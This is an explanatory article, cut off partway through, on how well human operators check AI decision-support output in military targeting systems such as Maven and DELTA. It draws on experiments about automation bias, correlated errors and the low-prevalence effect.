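# Operator skill and overload in AI-enabled military command

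## What do human mediators do in AI-enabled command?

Military command means turning information about a situation into orders. Commanders have a staff of officers, organised into sections such as intelligence, operations and logistics, who gather reports, compare them and condense them so that one person can make a decision. Since the late 2010s, armed forces have been giving part of this work to software. An AI decision-support system detects, ranks, summarises or recommends, and leaves the formal decision to a person. It may pick out what looks like a tank in a drone video, draft an intelligence report, or list the aircraft that could reach a target soonest.

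A human mediator is a person who interprets, checks or passes on AI output between machines, staff and commanders. Examples include the analyst who confirms that the AI has correctly identified a tank and the operations officer who forwards it as a target. In March 2026, during the US war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command said that humans always make the final decision on whether to engage a target, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. The value of that assurance also depends on people earlier in the process, because several of them and at least one model have already determined what the commander sees by the time the commander decides.

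### Maven and DELTA

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 programme. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalls in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to Congress that in 2017 intelligence analysts commonly spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. He adds that image-recognition models alone were not enough, because analysts were still switching between eight unconnected screens.

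Maven puts the feeds on one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Models mark possible targets in live video with a yellow box. In the same program, the user can select a box, compare the weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. Maven now also uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to answer questions about documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action (candidate plans).

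Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, a senior Pentagon official told a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). At least half of those users therefore had less than nine months on the system. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) describes a further expansion of access from 1 October.

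Ukraine's counterpart, DELTA, began as a digital map and has become a cloud-based system for the whole Ukrainian military (Matei and Reed, 2025, *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*). Its tools include Avengers, which scans thousands of video streams at once for enemy equipment, and Vezha, which processes drone footage so that analysts can identify and classify what it shows. Another tool, Mission Control, manages drone operations, and by October 2026 it held records of more than three million strike missions, according to *Зростання в 9 разів*, by the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна. Mission Control also feeds a scheme in which drone units earn points for verified kills (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war*), so the units have a stake in how their strikes are scored. In November 2026 Germany signed a letter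 of intent to become the first foreign country with access to DELTA, though not to Ukraine's combat data, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine's DELTA* (2026).

### From sensor to order

*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, gives an invented case in which a sensor network picks up a group of armoured vehicles in a contested valley. The vehicles stand too far apart for a defence and too irregularly for an attack. CSIS's description of Maven covers what a user would do with such a sighting. It refers to "users" without assigning the steps to particular posts, but in a standard NATO staff the intelligence section would handle the first steps and the operations section the later ones.

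An intelligence report begins before any software runs, when someone decides which valley a sensor will watch. That person is guessing where the enemy matters, and the choice leaves other valleys unwatched. People later in the chain cannot make up for images that were never collected.

The model then labels some objects and passes over the rest without human involvement. False alarms go to an analyst, who may reject them, but missed objects are never passed on for review. Analysts couldn't check everything the model passes over by hand, because there is too much imagery. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

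The analyst is the first person to see the flagged formation. If the model has marked a tank, the analyst can, at least in principle, check the label by looking at the sensor data. The soldiers in Pfaff's example have a harder job because the model has flagged the formation only as odd. They come up with two explanations: a feint, or a screen for something valuable such as air defence. They then set the model to search for electromagnetic signals and supply traffic that would favour one or the other. The analyst adds context and corroboration, and ideally removes false detections. But an analyst may also dismiss a real anomaly as noise or treat a probability as a certainty. Pfaff lists the second error among the ways AI can distort a staff's understanding.

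Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or lack of output instead of checking for oneself, makes the second error more likely. Matei and Reed, drawing on earlier work, note that people are especially prone to it once a system has proved reliable. An analyst who has seen the yellow box be right two hundred times does have some reason to trust it. A missing box is a harder problem, because the analyst may simply assume there is nothing to find.

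After a detection is confirmed, a targeting or operations officer still has to decide whether to make it a target. In a video quoted in Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, a hostile commentary, the Pentagon's AI chief demonstrates Maven by moving a detection into the targeting workflow with "left click, right click, left click". The clicks are easy, but the officer must judge whether the vehicles are worth a strike, which weapon to use and who else is nearby. Maven shows information on friendly forces and civilians in the same view and ranks the candidate weapons. The officer filters by choosing which detections to pursue, and can go wrong by assuming a ranked list is complete or by losing the analyst's doubts along the way, since a doubt such as "possibly a screen for air defence" is hard to record in a target list. The officer therefore needs situation awareness, which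 means understanding what is happening, what it means and what is likely to follow. A tidy map helps the officer see what is happening, but it helps less certainly with interpreting events and anticipating what comes next.

The commander sets purpose and priorities, decides how much risk to accept, and takes responsibility. Commanders also tend to see less of the raw data than the people below them. Matei and Reed consider this a strength, arguing that each level should receive only what it needs. In their example, set near Bakhmut, an intelligence officer gets a single alert that a suspected armoured column has halted at a possible artillery staging point. He requests a strike through DELTA without looking at the full feeds. This is efficient but also a little alarming, because the same man is both analyst and requester, so two checks have become one, and he does not see what the filter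 left out.

Commanders also face questions that more data may not answer. Pfaff calls these mysteries, as distinct from puzzles, using terms from John Kay and Mervyn King's book *Radical Uncertainty*. A puzzle, such as the type of a vehicle, has a right answer that more data can help to find. A mystery, such as what the enemy intends by the odd formation, may never yield one. A commander who has to approve a machine-generated plan cannot look up whether it is right. Even the outcome is weak evidence of the plan's quality, Pfaff points out, since a failed plan may have been the best available and a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation.

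After approval, one person turns the decision into an order with a time and a weapon, and another watches the effects through video and other sensor feeds. The first can act on outdated information if the vehicles have moved or others have arrived since the analyst last looked. The second can misjudge the damage, and that error then becomes part of the data for the next decision.

This arrangement is usually called human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the system's proposed action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene, as with a ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles unless a sailor stops it. If the person does nothing, the weapon fires, whereas with a human in the loop there is no strike. Maven, as Cooper and CSIS describe it, keeps a human in the loop for strikes. But it sifts imagery without anyone's approval,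 so the term applies only to what happens to objects the software has already flagged.

### Switchers

The path above follows one report through one line of people, but a working headquarters receives many reports at once, from different systems and for different teams. Some human mediators, called switchers, must therefore move attention, information or control between several systems or teams.

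The military use of "switcher" comes from *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), a CSIS report that proposes three staff designs. In one of them, clusters of AI agents (programs that pursue a goal with some independence) each run a whole planning cycle within seconds, and a human switcher, probably the commander, compares the results. The commander might tell one cluster to plan an area defence and another to plan a pre-emptive attack by fire, then choose between the plans or combine them. Jensen and Strohmeyer take the idea from the American sociologist Harrison White, who described people as switching between "netdoms", small social settings in which particular roles prevail.

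Sociologists also know the term "switcher" from Manuel Castells, who uses it to describe a position of power that has little to do with workload. His *A Network Theory of Power* (2011) defines switchers as those who control "the connecting points between various strategic networks", for example between political leaders and the media, or between scientific and military networks. They are often groups rather than individuals. Whoever joins two networks has a say in what crosses between them, so a staff officer who decides which machine findings reach an ally or a commander holds a small share of that power.

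Jensen and Strohmeyer expect China's armed forces to target switchers with jamming and false data, and perhaps with blackmail or assassination, because so few people would have the training to replace them.

With Maven, analysts no longer have to work across the eight displays that Stanley described or copy findings from one to another. But an officer with one display may still have to switch between a target in the valley, a question from the air component and a new alert forty kilometres away.

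### Competence and capacity

Jensen and Strohmeyer raise two separate worries about how switchers might fail. Against a Chinese landing, they write, the defence would rely on "the quality of the human switcher", which makes it dependent on that person's competence to judge the output. They also warn that switchers could become "overwhelmed with competing information flows" and decide too late. This second worry is about capacity, or whether the person has enough time and attention to judge the output. Capacity runs short when workload, the demand that tasks place on a person's attention and time, exceeds what the person has.

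Jensen and Strohmeyer's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* identifies these risks but does not measure them. Jensen and Strohmeyer put the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and discussed the answers in three workshops of about ten experienced officers each. They call the results illustrative, and nobody timed the officers or counted mistakes. According to the summary on CSIS's site, the Pentagon's AI office supported the work, and Strohmeyer is a director at Scale AI, which sells AI software to the military. If anything, those ties would favour optimism about AI staffs, which makes the warnings a little more credible.

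One way to tell a lack of competence from a lack of capacity is to imagine giving the person an unhurried hour with the output. The analyst in Pfaff's valley lacks competence if they still cannot see why the formation is odd, and lacks capacity if they would have spotted the problem at once but had thirty other alerts waiting. The remedies differ because training does not give analysts more time, and extra analysts add little if none of them can recognise a decoy. In practice the two problems overlap, since a skilled person may need less time for each item, and a person short of time may rely on the machine whatever their skill.

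*AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) claims that many users without training in AI fundamentals and analytical reasoning treat models as a substitute for critical thinking. Pfaff's distinction suggests that users also need more competence further along the path. Recognising a vehicle takes a trained eye, but judging a model's account of enemy intentions takes knowledge of the enemy and some idea of how the model could have reached a plausible but wrong answer.

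AI might well help relieve the limits on staff capacity. In an interview quoted by CSIS, Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that staffs used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Software that collects the data could free much of that time for judgement, and Pfaff expects staffs to spend less time assembling the picture and more time testing what it means.

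Whether they do depends on whether commanders use the saving for more careful checks, fewer staff or more targets. CSIS also describes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, which found that a US Army corps using Maven matched the best targeting cell of the Iraq war with roughly 20 people, where the older cell drew on more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing rigour, but its evidence covers speed, output and headcount and includes no error rates.

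Harper quotes Stanley as saying that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the Iran war. That is about 342 a day, or one every four minutes. Many teams shared that work, so nobody can tell how long anyone looked at each target without knowing how many people checked them.

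## How much does reliability depend on the person checking the AI?

The figures for Maven's speed and output don't include the share of approved targets that were wrong. That share depends on the machine's error rate and on two habits of the person who checks its output, and a simple formula relates them.

Let p be the share of AI outputs that are wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of those wrong outputs that the checker rejects. Checkers also turn down some perfectly good outputs, and r is the share of correct outputs lost in this way. A fraction p(1 − c) of all outputs is then wrong but approved, and a fraction (1 − p)(1 − r) is correct and approved. Dividing the wrong approvals by all approvals gives:

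share of approvals that are wrong = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

In an example with invented numbers, an AI decision-support system nominates 1,000 targets, of which 900 are correct and 100 are wrong. The checker rejects 5 percent of the correct nominations, leaving 855. If the checker catches 80 percent of the wrong ones, 20 get through, and 2.3 percent of approvals are wrong. If a weaker checker using the same system catches only 30 percent, 70 get through, and the share rises to 7.6 percent. To bring the weaker checker's share down to 2.3 percent, engineers would have to cut the system's error rate from 10 percent to about 3 percent.

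Checking reduces the share of approvals that are wrong only if the person rejects wrong nominations at a higher rate (c) than correct ones (r), so a high catch rate is not enough by itself. If 10 percent of nominations are wrong, someone who decides each one by coin toss catches half the errors but also rejects half the correct nominations, and 10 percent of the approvals are still wrong. Approving everything also leaves the share at 10 percent. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, mentions an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." Those detections may all have been right, but a run of approvals can't show whether the officer would have rejected a wrong one.

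A checker who catches only 30 percent of bad nominations may still be able to tell good ones from bad. Psychologists study such judgements with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well a person distinguishes right from wrong) from the criterion (how much evidence the person wants before objecting). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work. By its formula, the 80 percent checker in the example could fall to 30 percent by becoming more reluctant to object, with no loss of sensitivity. That person would then reject about one in 900 correct nominations, down from 45. Because the drop comes from reluctance to object, more practice at recognising tanks would do little to reverse it.

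### Measuring people as well as machines

Real values for p, c and r are hard to find. In 2019 Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led the US Army's work on future armoured vehicles, said that automation should be at least as good as a human. Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI* quotes him on how many targets people find when scanning from behind a gunsight: "It's somewhere between 80 and 85 percent." That figure measures how often people find targets, not how often they catch the software's mistakes. A gunner who finds four tanks in five may be better or worse at noticing that the software has put its yellow box around a tractor. Still, the remark is a reason not to assume that a human checker catches everything.

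*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* cites a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time in tests, compared with 84 percent for analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Those results are old by the standards of computer vision. They also can't be used as p, which counts only objects the model mislabelled, because an identification score can also count objects it missed.

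An accuracy figure with no stated denominator is even less help. Israeli military sources credited Lavender, software that scores people in Gaza as suspected militants, with about 90 percent accuracy. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* calls this claim unvalidated and notes that the sources did not specify the denominator. If 90 percent of the people Lavender flagged were militants, p is 10 percent. But a system that classifies 90 percent of militants and 90 percent of civilians correctly could also be called 90 percent accurate. If one person in a hundred is a militant, that system will be wrong about eleven of every twelve people it flags, because the base rate of militants, meaning their share of the population, is so low.

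Software can be better than people at finding things, but people may still have to make the harder judgement about what it has found. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat said that he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly identified a vehicle, but the conclusion that it was a threat was wrong. A test of image recognition would still count the episode as a success.

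Armed forces could measure catch rates by running an experiment like the one in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) on their own analysts and software. In that experiment, cadets from the US Military Academy and members of the public used the wing taper, wing tips and tail to judge whether aircraft were their own side's or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person classified ten aircraft. Some received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and the advice was accurate in some conditions and inaccurate in others. The catch rate is the share of inaccurate advice that people refuse, and r is the share of accurate advice they refuse. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly advises commanders to consider the capabilities and limits of the human-machine team as a single system. Without evidence of what the person adds, "human in the loop" is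 mostly a reassuring phrase. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make this complaint about AI decision systems in general.

### A second checker

Suppose a second person, who also catches 80 percent of wrong nominations, reviews everything the first one approves. If the two err independently, the second catches 16 of the 20 wrong nominations that remain, and 4 pass. If they miss the same nominations, all 20 pass. Testing the second person separately wouldn't show which is true, because the score would be 80 percent either way.

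Between those extremes, the result depends on how strongly the misses correlate. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use the general formula. If two checkers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then both miss a share

m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

If each checker misses 20 percent of errors, both miss 4 errors in a hundred when ρ, the correlation between their misses, is zero, 12 when it is one half and 20 when it is one. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which concerns AI models that check each other, gives the same limits in general form. The joint error rate can't exceed the error rate of the better checker, and it falls below the product of the two rates only if each checker tends to succeed where the other fails.

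Actual correlations depend a good deal on who is checking whom. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people and four AI models at spotting synthetic images that might serve as legal evidence. The models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between them, while the correlation between people and any one model was only 0.26 to 0.34. If those values carried over to the invented case, which is not guaranteed, a person paired with a model would let through 8 or 9 wrong nominations, while two models would let through about 15 to 17. This is a fair argument for keeping a human in the chain, even one no more accurate than the software.

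Checkers who work separately can still err on the same cases, because some cases are hard for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Similarly, two analysts are both likely to struggle to identify a vehicle half-hidden under camouflage netting.

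Checking becomes less reliable when one checker sees another's answer first. In a trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, an AI model's diagnosis included everything on a doctor's list in 48 percent of sampled cases when the model saw the list first, compared with 3 percent when the model answered first. People are open to the same influence. An operations officer who sees that an analyst has already confirmed a target is no longer judging it independently, so the second approval may add little to the first.

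### Shared-source errors

The hardest errors to catch are shared-source errors, which human and machine both make because they rely on the same faulty data. One example is an old database entry, of the kind at issue in the 2026 strike at Minab in Iran. If the entry lists a building as an ammunition store, the model nominates the building as a target, and the analyst looks it up in the same database and finds the nomination confirmed. The analyst has made no mistake of reasoning, and checking the entry more carefully wouldn't reveal the error. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the same point about research, where people and AI systems may rely on the same literature and datasets, and combining their correlated errors doesn't produce independent confirmation.

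Suppose that 30 of the 100 wrong nominations come from shared data, and that the checker catches all of the other 70. Even with the greatest possible skill, 3.4 percent of this checker's approvals are wrong, which is worse than the result for the 80 percent checker with no shared-source errors. More reviewers using the same database would not catch the remaining 30. Catching them would require new information, such as a recent photograph or a call to someone who knows the street.

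The table sets these cases side by side. Each checker wrongly rejects 5 percent of the correct nominations they see.

| Check on 1,000 nominations, 100 of them wrong | Wrong ones approved | Correct ones approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10.0% |
| One checker, catch rate 30% | 70 | 855 | 7.6% |
| One checker, catch rate 80% | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Two checkers at 80%, independent misses | 4 | 812 | 0.5% |
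| Two checkers at 80%, identical misses | 20 | 812 | 2.4% |
| One checker who catches all but 30 shared-source errors | 30 | 855 | 3.4% |

With identical misses, the second checker makes the share slightly worse, because that person removes correct nominations and no wrong ones.

Agreement between checkers is weak evidence that they are right until someone has measured how often they are wrong together. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals record the doctor's own diagnosis, run the model on the same cases and count the joint errors. This takes a large sample. In their worked example, a doctor and model whose errors really were independent would pass the proposed safety test in only 3 percent of audits of 1,000 cases, and in 60 percent of audits of 20,000 cases. Each case also needs a known right answer. Hospitals can often establish one, but an army may never learn who was in a building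 it destroyed.

### Rare errors

A better model gives the checker fewer errors to find, and people are bad at finding things that seldom appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searching images missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of images did.

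Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. People were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare, but their ability to distinguish targets from everything else did not reliably change. The smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may be inflated, but the direction is consistent. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, so expertise offers no obvious protection. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in either 10 or 50 percent of images, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. All these experiments concern rare objects in images, so applying them to rare mistakes in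 a model's labels is an inference, though a small one.

Suppose the model in the invented case improves until only 1 percent of its nominations are wrong, and the checker's catch rate falls from 80 to 70 percent as a result. Three wrong nominations now pass instead of 20, so the better model is still a clear improvement. But the checker now stops only 7 errors, down from 80. If the checker still rejects 5 percent of correct nominations, only about one objection in eight will be justified. With seven false objections for every sound one, the commander may reasonably start to discount them and the checker may stop raising them.

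### Unequal costs

Whether that reluctance is a fault depends on the consequences of the errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines the best threshold for rejecting an output as the odds that the output is correct, multiplied by the stakes of handling a correct output properly relative to those of handling a wrong one properly. If the stakes are equal and 10 percent of outputs are wrong, the checker should object only when the signs of error are at least nine times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one. If 1 percent are wrong, the threshold rises to 99, so the checker is right to grow more reluctant as errors become rarer.

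In targeting, wrong approvals and wrong rejections are seldom equally harmful. A wrong approval may kill a family, and a wrong rejection may leave a rocket launcher free to fire on one's own troops. If a wrong approval is 99 times as harmful as a wrong rejection, the threshold at 1 percent falls back to even odds. The formula for the share of wrong approvals doesn't account for this harm, so it counts a strike on an empty decoy the same as a strike on a hospital. It also leaves out the correct nominations that a second check rejects. In the table, an independent second checker stops 16 wrong nominations but also rejects about 43 correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the targets were.

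Time is missing too, since every check takes some. Nor does the formula cover the targets, or the civilians, that the model never marked.

### Does the pair beat the better of the two?

The comparison so far has been between a machine with a checker and the same machine without one. A harder test is whether the pair does better than either the person or the machine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations; 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. On average, the pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the machine alone (g = −0.23). In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output,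 as with Maven.

The average combines cases where people were better than the AI at the task, in which the pair beat both (g = 0.46), with cases where the AI was better, in which the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In classifying birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 and the pair 90. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 and the pair 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. That seems plausible, but it doesn't always hold. In the simulated decisions to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, purely random advice still reduced participants' accuracy by about 20 percent.

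More recent work mostly confirms the 2024 result. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers that barely overlap with the earlier set. Pairs of a person and an AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). *Confirmation bias* (2025) had given some reason to hope that this deficit was fading, noting that it disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. The −0.35 estimate rests on only 171 effect sizes, AI agents did most of the reviewing, and the human audits of their work were small. The studies also exclude simple image classifiers, so they apply more to Maven's language models than to its yellow boxes. Pairs did better where the person and the machine handled separate parts of a task, although that finding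 is exploratory.

A human check can be worth keeping even when it increases the total number of mistakes. In the invented case, the machine alone makes 100 mistakes. The checker who catches 30 percent of them lets 70 through and adds 45 wrong rejections, for a total of 115, so the pair is less accurate than the machine. But the pair also approves 30 fewer wrong targets. An army that cares far more about wrong strikes than missed ones could reasonably keep the checker, though it should want a better one.

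Reliability also depends on how the person's judgement is combined with the AI's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* summarises a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined doctors with AI models were more accurate than doctors alone or models alone, because doctors and models made different errors. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares combining judgements in this way with showing a person the AI's answer and asking for approval. It finds that advice works well only if people can tell good advice from bad, or at least have the right general readiness to accept it. Accepting more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can hurt when the person is more accurate. Combining judgements also has limits. Guo and colleagues prove that once errors correlate strongly enough, no rule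 that weighs two answers by confidence can be more accurate than the better judge, although their simple threshold for that correlation holds only for judges whose accuracy is not far from guessing.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the experiments underestimate how well people can work with AI. They found that only 10 of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis included conditions in which participants were told whether their answers were right. The typical participant did about 30 trials in a single session, with no practice. Human–AI pairs tended to do better with feedback (g = 0.12) than without it (g = −0.17), and the gap was wider where the AI also gave explanations. The evidence is correlational, and neither average differs clearly from zero.

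Their argument still has some merit, because nobody can learn when to distrust a machine without finding out when it was wrong. But Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial made people even more reluctant to report rare targets, presumably by reminding them how rare the targets were. Analysts may learn from feedback both which of the model's labels to doubt and that doubting them is usually a waste of effort.

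## Which operators catch AI errors, and do armed forces train for it?

To reject a false tank label, an analyst has to know what a tank looks like from above. It also helps to know how the AI fails, for instance that a model trained on summer footage may make mistakes after snowfall. The analyst also needs calibrated confidence, meaning that their trust in themselves and in the AI matches how often each is right. Even an analyst who sees the mistake will approve the target if they are unwilling to object to software that has been right all week or to a colonel who wants the target approved by noon.

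Researchers have run fairly large experiments on task skill and general knowledge of AI. They have some evidence on confidence, but know very little about who will contradict a superior.

### Experience with AI

The largest experiment, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city-dwellers.

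Participants did the same friend-or-foe aircraft task as the US Military Academy cadets, with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft and some identifying features partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, participants answered, saw advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested, and they randomized whether the advice was right.

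They also scored each person's background in AI, using a two-question quiz and questions about how much the person had heard or read about AI and their experience with programming and AI applications. People with the least background had a 20 percent chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 percent in the middle of the scale and fell to 16 percent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. In their view, novices are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge rely on it too much, and well-informed people know when to check it.

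If that is right, a short introductory course could make staff more likely to over-rely on AI. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people and didn't train anyone, and the curve shows only how often people deferred to the AI, which is not always a mistake. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly, so there is also little data at the top of the scale.

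Among people who had scored badly in practice, the share of switches that led to the right answer rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. This suggests that knowing about AI helps people choose which advice to take, but it doesn't show that they understood how a particular system fails. A person may be able to explain how engineers train a neural network without knowing that their current detector confuses fuel trucks with missile launchers.

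Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice aircraft right switched their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

### Cadets and civilians

Horowitz and Kahn later worked with Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point to give the same test to 236 cadets, as they report in *What is Human in Judgment?* They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent.

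Those percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. The researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8 percent of the time and civilians about 18 percent, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Cadets therefore caught at most about 92 percent of the AI's errors, and civilians at most about 82 percent. The true rates could be lower, because participants who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no need to switch.

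The cadets also responded to information about the adviser's quality. They switched in 8.5 percent of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when told that it was still under test, while the civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 percent). This is some evidence of calibrated confidence. However, the researchers assigned both the description and the correctness of the advice at random, so the description did not indicate whether the advice was right. The cadets reacted sensibly to what they were told, but an analyst in the field may have to notice a drop in a system's accuracy without being told.

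The researchers tentatively credit West Point's training, which is plausible, but the groups differed in many other ways. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. More cadets studied technical subjects, they knew more about AI, and they took the test in 2025 instead of 2022. When the researchers accounted for AI background, trust in AI and practice scores, none of these predicted who would follow wrong advice, but being a cadet still did. Training may explain that difference, or West Point may admit people who were already harder to mislead.

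Cadets were no better than civilians at accepting correct AI advice. The researchers report that cadets rejected it in 44 percent of trials and civilians in 45 percent. Both figures are probably too high, because the trial counts suggest that they include people who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. Still, cadets seem to be better only at resisting wrong advice, so an army that wants staff to use correct advice may need to train that skill separately.

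### What officers say they trust

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College studied a more senior group, surveying officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). He used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a described system to find out which ones change people's answers. Officers trusted AI more for strategic decisions when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise and left humans some control. Oversight, especially international oversight, also increased trust. The officers weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission, and Lushenko concludes that they don't simply defer to machines.

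Lushenko has also run a survey experiment on battlefield AI, described in Brookings' *Trust but verify*, that varied nine attributes of the technology. More worryingly, he warns in an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), that officers may approve technologies they do not trust. If so, teaching them to doubt the machine won't be enough, because some already doubt it and approve it anyway.

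Part of the explanation may be social. Lushenko notes in a 2026 article that leaders set the norms in a unit, and that people may trust AI because they see colleagues using it. The West Point researchers add that standing procedures could instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An analyst who approved a bad target under such procedures would be following orders, so training that analyst to resist automation bias would not address the cause. The researchers suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. Nobody in their own experiment had a superior to contradict, so its results are weak evidence about willingness to object.

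Surveys and short experiments have other limits as evidence about combat. An officer who expresses distrust of an imaginary system may still accept a real one's output when tired. The aircraft experiments recorded real choices, but mistakes could not kill anyone, and the cadets earned extra credit worth 0.1 percent of the course for taking part. About half the advice was wrong, whereas a fielded model might be wrong once in a hundred times, and people are worse at spotting rare errors. Participants also did one task at a time, and people tend to check automation less when they have several. The researchers also could not test whether people notice something the AI has failed to flag.

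The first experiment's results may be too pessimistic because its subjects were civilians. Horowitz and Kahn argued that there was no reason to expect the public to differ from people who identify aircraft for a living, but their later study found that cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as similar civilians. Fear, fatigue and haste could easily cancel that advantage in combat, but nobody has measured their effect on it.

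### Checking fluent text

Participants in the aircraft experiments could look at the aircraft themselves. Maven's language models also produce written answers, and the evidence on how people check them is less encouraging.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments run at the Wharton School with 1,372 people and about 9,600 trials. The experiments used an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

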